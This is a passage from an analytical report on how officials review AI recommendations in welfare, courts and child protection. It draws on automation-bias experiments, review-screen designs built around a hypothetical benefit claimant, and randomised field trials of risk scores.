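Better chatbots helped caseworkers more on average, but individual wrong suggestions did harm. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a right suggestion and a plausible wrong one. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38% of these questions correctly. A right suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%. On the easiest of these questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so they misled many caseworkers who would otherwise have answered correctly.

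The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its true accuracy. They also ignored a lot of good advice, and those with a perfect chatbot still answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than misplaced trust as chatbots improve.

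Their results make it possible to estimate when a caseworker and a chatbot together would do better than either alone. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share *a* of those 35 questions. Caseworkers who see its suggestions will then answer correctly on a share of

0.73*a* + 0.185(1 − *a*)

Caseworkers alone get 38% of answers right. They would do better with the chatbot if it is right more than about 36% of the time, so even a poor chatbot would help them on balance. But if it is right more than about 41% of the time, they would get more answers right by copying every suggestion.

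The estimate assumes that people respond to suggestions the same way however accurate the chatbot is. The trial supports this, since caseworkers agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots at similar rates. But the questions were unusually hard, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. In an office, a caseworker with time to read the policy manual could correct more of the chatbot's mistakes.

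Multiple-choice questions probably also make chatbots look more accurate than they would be in practice. A real assistant from the company Nava, which inspired the trial, got 85% of a sample of the questions right in multiple-choice form but 76% when it had to write its own answers. Caseworkers using a real chatbot would also have to word their questions clearly, whereas in the trial the suggestion appeared without their having to ask.

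### Earlier results on people and AI together

The caseworkers fit a pattern from earlier research. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

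These results are dated because the experiments used AI systems that developers have since replaced. As AI improves, adding a person will reduce accuracy on more tasks, unless people also get better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

A trial with 50 doctors, also from 2024, had a similar result. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The caseworkers in Los Angeles gained far more from their chatbots about a year later, possibly because the caseworkers saw a suggestion with every question, while the doctors had to decide what to ask.

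An agency that must keep a person involved in decisions may care more about whether the tool improves its officials' decisions than whether officials using it outperform the AI alone. The caseworker trial is encouraging on the first question. The comparison with AI alone matters when an agency presents human review as a safeguard against the tool's errors.

### The effort of making a correction

Reviewers may also accept a wrong recommendation because correcting it is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of this. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited the participants from a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants saw a figure beside each table,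 which an AI had supposedly extracted, and could accept or reject it. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them.

Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, this extra work made people less likely to correct errors. But it also made them less likely to reject correct figures. Their accuracy on the scored tables was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click "incorrect", and a fuller analysis found no difference. In terms of the hit rate model, the extra work made people more inclined to accept the AI's answer but no worse at judging it.

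That change could still harm someone like Dana. If her agency requires reviewers to justify only their overrides in writing, they will probably leave more wrongful refusals in place and make fewer wrongful payments. The total number of errors might stay the same while more of them harmed claimants.

Accuracy also varied with attitudes to AI. Fewer than half the participants had completed a survey about AI a week earlier. Among these, sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. They might do worse than enthusiasts with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other trait could explain the difference.

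Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. The second result seems at odds with the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, though three tables may be too few to form a lasting impression.

Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or a wrong digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count to spot the error. Dana's tool makes this last kind of mistake, since the amount on her payslip is correct.

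### Crowd workers and experts

Beck and colleagues used crowd workers, who earn small sums for online tasks and may want to finish quickly. Critics of automation bias research argue that these workers have little reason to check an AI's advice, unlike an official who is responsible for the decision. If so, such experiments would underestimate how well officials check AI advice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers some support for this objection. It compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unlike their jobs. Three studies tested experts on realistic work and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found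 no bias also tested experts on realistic work.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a tally of 13 studies with different tasks and measures. The survey reports that nine studies found bias, but its groups add up to ten, so it either counted one study twice or gave the wrong total. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present case, and Ziadeh and Knoche recognise that this difficulty may itself increase reliance on AI. A fairer test would give crowd workers and experts the same task and the same wrong advice.

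In one experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, giving them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

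Other medical research has similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong recommendations more often, and that people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to check.

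These experiments were still simulations, so no patient could be harmed. The Joint Research Centre's professionals chose applicants for a living, but not usually for their speed at adding numbers, so they also fall between the two sides of the dispute. The Los Angeles caseworkers' task was closer to their ordinary work, although on average they said only about half the questions resembled situations they met day to day.

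Carelessness does not adequately explain the crowd workers' mistakes either. Beck and colleagues report that participants often spent longer on each table than expected, and that a bonus did not improve their accuracy. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, 37% of the professional caseworkers failed a check of whether they had read an instruction carefully, but they were not significantly less accurate than the rest. The researchers kept them in the main results because they thought such inattention might reflect the competing demands of real casework.

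Results from crowd workers therefore probably exaggerate the bias in skilled professionals, but professionals doing familiar work can still follow advice they would have considered wrong had they judged the case alone. An agency cannot assume that qualified reviewers are free of this bias.

### Caseload, fatigue and years of routine

Even an experiment with the right participants can differ from a real office in how many cases reviewers see and how often the AI is wrong.

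| Experiment | Cases per person | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 12 pairs of applicants | Not fixed in advance, because a working model gave the advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 10 aircraft | About half the time |
| Gosciak and colleagues | 45 questions | Between 0% and 47% of the time |
| Beck and colleagues | 10 tables | 4 of the 7 scored tables |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 mammograms | 12 of 50 |

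A reviewer who handles 40 refusals a day would see as many cases in little more than a day as participants saw in the longest of these experiments. If the tool were wrong 5% of the time, only about two of each day's 40 refusals would be mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so the hit rates in these experiments may be higher than reviewers in such an office would achieve.

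The caseworker trial gives some evidence against this, because participants agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. But they did not find out after each question whether they had been right, and they had little chance in half an hour to learn how far to trust the chatbot. Some officials work for years without such feedback. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they were never told how their own decisions or the AI's turned out.

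The experiments provide even less evidence about caseload. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give comparable reviewers different numbers of cases per hour, with the same planted errors, and none of these five experiments did so. Kahn and colleagues imposed a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, but a rushed decision about ten images puts a different strain on reviewers than a backlog that lasts for months.

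The trial provides a little evidence about tiredness within a session. Caseworkers answered faster as it went on, with or without a chatbot. Accuracy rose slightly among those who saw the chatbot's suggestions and fell slightly among those who didn't, so the chatbot may have helped people who were getting tired. But a typical question took less than 40 seconds, and the whole trial was much shorter than a working day.

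The experiments also tested how people used advice they were shown, so they could not measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alert and the official therefore does nothing. Dana's agency faces this problem with the claims it pays without review. The caseworker trial could not show whether people would keep consulting a chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a similar assistant tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

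The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and those with more were only slightly more accurate. But all of them were seeing the trial's suggestions for the first time, so the trial does not show how experience with the tool affects reviewers. An official who has accepted thousands of correct recommendations may stop opening the payslips. Another may have learned that the tool misreads back pay and check for it every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research that follows people through sustained use of AI, so it is unclear which response is more common.

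## Experiments on the design of control interfaces

Reviewers often follow wrong advice even on familiar work, so researchers have looked for control interfaces that help people notice when the advice is wrong. Dana's reviewer might see the payslips behind her score, an explanation of why the tool gave her 35, a figure for how reliable the score is, and an alert if her income records conflict. The interface can also ask the reviewer for reasons, send the claim to a specialist or a second reviewer, or make the reviewer decide before seeing the recommendation. Audit logs record what happened, and a stop function turns the tool off.

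According to Gaube and colleagues, these features have to ensure that the people overseeing a system have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Dana's reviewer could fail because the payslips are missing, because they are three menus away, or because nothing on the screen suggests that one of them covers six weeks.

### Alerts and dashboards in air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to air traffic control, where software predicts flight paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends changes of course. The alerts use colour, flashing lights and sound. They reduce the time controllers spend scanning for conflicts, but controllers then must work out why an alert has appeared and whether it is real. Supervisors have a dashboard that shows how busy each sector of airspace is, so they can merge quiet sectors and split busy ones, although each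 change may require controllers to hand aircraft over to one another. This is a worked example rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much work the tools save overall.

False alerts are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose Dana's agency adds an alert that appears for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers would get 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. People who find that two in three alerts are false may start dismissing them all. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decision-making, mentions this "alert fatigue" among physicians. If the agency cut false alerts to 2% of right recommendations, reviewers would get only 19 of them, and most alerts would be correct.

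### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. If Dana's screen showed "monthly income above the limit" as the reason for her score, the explanation would describe the tool's calculation accurately and make the refusal look sound.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which explanations encouraged people to accept an AI's recommendations but improved their performance no more than a confidence figure did. If explanations make reviewers accept both right and wrong outputs more often, the hit rate and the false override rate both fall, and reviewers are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

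Explanations work better when they make an output easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In Dana's case, "this payment covers 14 March to 24 April" would probably meet that condition, because the reviewer could confirm it from the payslip, but a chart of 15 weighted factors probably wouldn't. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

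Ziadeh and Knoche found that showing evidence against a recommendation increased trust in the system in some studies but only added mental effort in others. They also report that subject experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations and more on information about how the model works overall. An experienced caseworker might therefore learn more from one warning that the tool misreads back pay than from a new explanation with every claim. More detail also takes more work to read, and overloaded people may accept whatever the system recommends or avoid using it.

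### The parole study

A fairness explanation shows how a tool's errors differ between groups. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates, whose profiles drew on real criminal records. Half the participants were Black and half were white. Each made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated the AI so that its recommendations were right half the time, and generated the charts at random.

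| | Alone | With AI | With AI and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap expected from chance alone | About 28 points | About 20 points | About 14 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

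Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the different numbers of decisions could explain the result. They measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so even someone with no bias would usually show a gap through luck. For example, a person who gets three of four Black candidates right and two of four white candidates right has a gap of 25 points. With *n* candidates in each group and an accuracy of *p*, chance alone produces an average gap of roughly

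0.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula gives the chance figures in the table, and the observed gaps are all slightly smaller than those figures. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. A fairer test would give people the same number of decisions each way.

The average share of parole denials that were right also rose, from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the chart. But half the candidates had gone on to reoffend and about 60% of all decisions were right, so more than half of all denials must have been right even when people worked alone. The 45% probably comes from averaging each person's share, which was based on very few denials.

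The charts did not clearly change how often people followed the AI. Participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the screen with the chart harder to use.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the estimated chance that an output is right. It is useful only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs marked "90%" are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often badly calibrated. Dana's tool could also attach a high confidence figure to her refusal.

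A well-calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

Suppose Dana's tool marks 200 claims as doubtful and gets 140 right. If reviewers working alone would get 130 right, encouraging them to ignore the tool on these claims adds 10 errors. If they can phone employers and get 170 right, the same advice removes 30 errors. The display therefore helps most when reviewers have information that the tool lacks. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a more encouraging result from medicine, a 2020 study in which AI assistance with confidence scores improved diagnoses more than assistance without them.

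A system can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can make people less likely to rely on wrong answers, depending on the wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Both findings could be true if people accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

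The AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not. Adding an explanation made no difference. Participants were only slightly less confident when the AI's advice was wrong, so an agency could not rely on reviewers' doubts to find the AI's errors.

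### Judging before seeing the advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions if they decide before seeing an AI's assessment. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the third case contradicted the witness statements.

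When the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. The people who judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change it as their final verdict. Their accuracy dropped to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for people who confirmed or changed the rating before giving their own judgement. This 9-point difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

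Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's incorrect rating, so many others must have chosen "medium", which was also wrong. An agency that counted only how often reviewers agreed with the AI would miss this kind of influence.

The researchers repeated the experiment with nine cases, clearer evidence and 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. First judgements were again closer to the evidence when people hadn't seen the wrong rating. Once everyone had seen it, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. The participants were not officials and their verdicts had no consequences, but the result suggests that an agency should protect the first judgement from later revision. Agudo and colleagues propose that the AI give a second opinion after the person has decided, and that someone else settle disagreements. This resembles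 the procedure that Berger and colleagues analysed, in which the tie-breaker hasn't seen the AI's answer.

Deciding first may also make people resist good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which an AI disagreed with an answer that one of 27 people had already given. Each extra point in the person's confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. At that rate, someone with a 50% chance of switching at confidence level 2 would have about a 16% chance at level 5.

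Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of AI advice, for example by making people decide before they see it. In a 2021 experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw it first, but still followed some of it. *AI Watchdog*, however, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People often disliked the designs that most reduced over-reliance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

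### Reasons, specialists and second reviewers

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists designs that have reduced over-reliance, including asking people to give reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Which decisions need a reason matters, because Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took extra work. An agency that wants to avoid biasing decisions should therefore require the same effort to accept advice as to override it.

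A second check can also make it easier to accept an estimate than to change it. Agudo and colleagues note that when an official changes a RisCanvi estimate, another person has to validate the change. This may prevent careless overrides, but it gives a busy official a reason to leave the estimate alone. The agency could instead have the second person review a random sample of both agreements and overrides.

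It is also uncertain how much a second person adds. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether two people searching the same images miss fewer rare targets than one. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Giving each a different task may reduce this risk. In Dana's agency, one could check income and the other whether the decision follows from it.

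Sending doubtful claims to a specialist makes sense if the specialist knows something the ordinary reviewer doesn't. Dana needs someone who understands irregular pay. A simple rule could send that specialist every claim with a payslip covering more than a month, whatever the tool's score.

### Logs and stop functions

Audit logs help people find the cause of an error. In the air traffic example, the logs record every action by controllers and their conversations with pilots and supervisors. Gaube and colleagues also recommend recording the intermediate steps of a prediction, such as the wind estimate it used, so that experts can replay an incident and find what went wrong. A log for Dana's claim should therefore include the monthly income that the tool calculated, as well as its score of 35. It should also show whether the reviewer opened the payslips, though this wouldn't prove that the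 reviewer read them.

The EU's AI Act will require a stop function for high-risk systems, but the work has to continue after the software is stopped. Air traffic controllers cannot pause aircraft in flight while engineers investigate, so they need to be able to disable one faulty function and continue manually, or switch to a backup. Dana's agency could suspend automated refusals while continuing to pay the claims that score 60 or more. It would also need enough officials who can assess claims without the tool, and Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode this expertise.

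### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports use threat image projection to measure whether security officers notice rare threats. It adds a recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The officer then learns that it was a test, and the system records whether they caught it. Real weapons and bombs are so rare that, without such tests, an officer might work for years without finding out how many they would miss. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

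*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one officers then rated 600 of the test images and considered 34% unrealistic, either because of visual faults or because no attacker would place the threat that way (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

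Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores overstate how many real threats officers would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on the planted images also do better on a separate certification test.

Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. They added trials that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the ordinary targets without the added trials and 75.6% with them. False alarms did not increase significantly. A further experiment suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, rather than because of the feedback alone.

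The improvement did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers left out of the extra trials. In one experiment, students got better at finding a letter that appeared in those trials but not a letter that didn't. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often. An agency that planted only back pay errors might therefore make its reviewers better at finding those errors but not others.

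### Planted claims in welfare and immigration

Government auditors already use fictitious applicants. In covert tests reported in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, applied for subsidised health insurance under invented identities. All four of its applicants for 2024 got coverage, although GAO never supplied documents that the programme had requested for some of them. Of its 20 applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

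These tests exposed weaknesses in the programme's enrolment controls, but they did not measure how well individual officials review an AI's output. GAO also warns that the results do not apply to enrolled people in general. To test its reviewers, a welfare agency would have to put fictitious claims, with payslips and a recommendation from the AI tool, in their ordinary queue. It would also have to create matching records in any database the reviewers might consult.

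Which errors the agency plants would affect real claimants. If it planted only fraudulent claims, reviewers might become more suspicious of everyone, including Dana. It should also plant claims from eligible people whom the tool recommends refusing, and unusual claims that the tool gets right.

A reviewer who sees 40 refusals a day could receive one planted claim daily without much extra work. That would produce about 20 results a month. If the reviewer caught 12, their true hit rate could be from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range to justify disciplining them. An office of 25 reviewers would have 500 results a month, enough to estimate its overall hit rate to within about four percentage points. The agency would have to keep planting claims for that figure to stay valid, because reviewers might become less alert if it stopped.

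Immigration agencies could do the same for visa applications that consist mainly of standard documents, such as bank statements and job letters. Asylum claims are less suitable because the right answer may depend on an interview, and experts can disagree about whether an account is credible. The agency might therefore not know which decisions to count as errors. Both kinds of test would take caseworkers' time away from real applications. A caseworker could spend an hour on a fictitious case, whereas an airport officer spends only a few seconds on a planted image.

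### A review screen for Dana's claim

Suppose the agency redesigns its screen using these results. Dana's claim opens with six months of payslips beside her declared income, and no score. A line above the latest payslip gives the dates the payment covers. The reviewer chooses to pay or refuse and types a one-line reason. If this choice differs from the tool's recommendation, the software sends the claim to a second official, who sees neither the score nor the first decision.

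| Feature | What it should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips beside declared income | Let the reviewer check the facts directly | Judgement |
| Dates that each payment covers | Make back pay quick to spot | Experiments in which explanations helped when they made checking easy |
| Score hidden until the reviewer decides | Protect the first judgement | Experiments by Agudo and colleagues, if the reviewer cannot then revise the decision |
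| Second official who decides without seeing the score | Settle disagreements independently | Ten datasets analysed by Berger and colleagues |
| One-line reason for paying or refusing | Make the reviewer think, with equal effort either way | Mixed experiments on forcing designs |
| Alert for conflicting income records | Draw attention to likely errors | Judgement, with a limit on false alerts |
| Specialist for irregular pay | Bring in missing knowledge | Judgement |
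| Log of calculated income, documents opened and decisions | Help people trace errors | Judgement |
| Button for a supervisor to suspend refusals | Limit the harm from a faulty tool | Judgement |
| Planted claims of several kinds | Measure and improve detection | Laboratory searches and airport practice, both unlike benefit claims |

The screen has no confidence figure, because the reviewer would see it too late to use it. It also has no fairness chart, because a reviewer cannot correct unequal error rates from a single file. The design would cost more than asking for a signature under a recommendation. To test whether it is worth the money, the agency could randomly assign reviewers to the old or new screen, plant the same claims in both queues, and compare the errors and the time taken.

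## What happens when officials use AI advice in real cases

In a court or a child protection office, nobody may ever learn the right answer, so field studies can rarely count hits and false overrides as experiments do. Some can show what happens to the people affected. The strongest are randomised trials, which decide at random whether officials see the advice. Observational studies compare cases that may differ in more than whether officials saw the advice. Most of this research concerns fairly simple risk scores rather than chatbots or agents.

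### The selective outcomes problem

When a judge jails someone before trial, the court never learns whether that person would have committed a crime or missed a hearing if released. An agency sees only the outcome of the decision it made, which researchers call the "selective labels" problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds this problem wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families they investigated.

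Outcomes are visible only for the people a judge releases, so counting them doesn't show how good the judge's decisions were overall. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 100 people, and a judge releases 40 of them anyway. Ten of the 40 commit a crime. The judge seems to have been right about the other 30, but nobody can check whether the 60 who went to jail would have offended. It isn't safe to assume that a quarter of them would have, because the judge may have picked the 40 for reasons that the records don't show, such as a job to return to.

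This problem is easier for Dana's agency, because an auditor can check after the refusal whether she qualified for rent support, while no audit can show what a jailed person would have done if released.

Without an experiment, researchers can sometimes learn some of the missing outcomes from courts that assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges, because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed. When judges act on information the algorithm lacks, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can in general give only a range for how the judges and the algorithm compare. A single figure requires assuming that the recorded facts explain who was released.

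### A randomised trial in child protection

In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether the teams could see a risk score for a household. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years, but the tool did not recommend a decision. The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not account for the new allegation, which only the workers knew about.

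Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which largely avoids the selective outcomes problem because those records exist whether or not the agency investigated. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% threshold. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a difference that meets the threshold (p = 0.046).

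The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them, and none of the six showed a statistically significant effect at the 5% level on its own in the full sample. They also found no significant change in how often people reported the children again. Grimon and Mills describe a trial of a similar tool elsewhere, but the pandemic disrupted it too much for it to detect effects on outcomes.

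More surprisingly, workers who had the score did not investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Yet the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm than the children not investigated in the control group. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. An agency that measured only how often workers followed the score would have wrongly concluded that they ignored it.

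The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well the algorithm could have done under assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. Their abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than their evidence on harm. They have better evidence that following the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

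The findings on race are fragile. Access to the score seemed to remove a large gap in investigations between low-scoring Black children and other low-scoring children, but only 170 children in the trial were Black. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant fall in health disparities. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a problem with a software command, and the corrected estimates are not statistically significant.

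### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit.

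*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature without the score, and 705 of 948 with it. Grimon and Mills point out that this analysis covers only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond.

Similar overall results can hide changes that cancel out. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the full trial and found modest shifts towards the recommendations. When the score was available, 45% of people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime were released on a signature, compared with 58% when it was not. People with low scores generally received cash bail less often when the score was available. But 28% of the group with scores committed a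 new crime, compared with 27% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the early cases to examine whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. It counts two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who then commits a crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The court can observe only the first kind.

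Randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Each group should contain about the same share of people, *N*, who would commit no crime if released on a signature. Some of them are released and the rest face unnecessary bail, so

unnecessary bail = *N* − share released who commit no crime

Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of the group without scores were released and committed no crime, compared with 53.1% of the group with scores. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower with the score. The share who were released and committed a crime was about 1.1 points lower. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in their fuller analysis. The method assumes that the score affects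 defendants only through the judge's decision.

The judge went against the AI recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and these overrides did not reliably correct the AI's errors. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so an agreement rate is a poor measure of how much a recommendation influences decisions.

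Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following the score, instead of leaving the decision to the judge, would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge alone was clearly preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.8 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Below that ratio, the data were insufficient to tell which was better. The recommendations of Llama 3, an older language model tested on the same information, were also harsher than the judge's decisions. These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and current models might do better.

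Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the full trial found no benefit, though they are certain of neither. The score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in this county, and bail itself may hardly affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently because of a bail decision. If so, even the 13-point shift among people who scored 5 would change the behaviour of fewer than one in 100 of them. The lack of benefit therefore does not show that judges use advice badly, because even a better score, used perfectly, might have made little difference in bail cases.

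### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally gave child protection workers wrong scores, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose. Green cites this case as evidence that oversight can work. From August 2016, staff who answered the county's child abuse hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The riskiest calls were marked for mandatory investigation, and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history.

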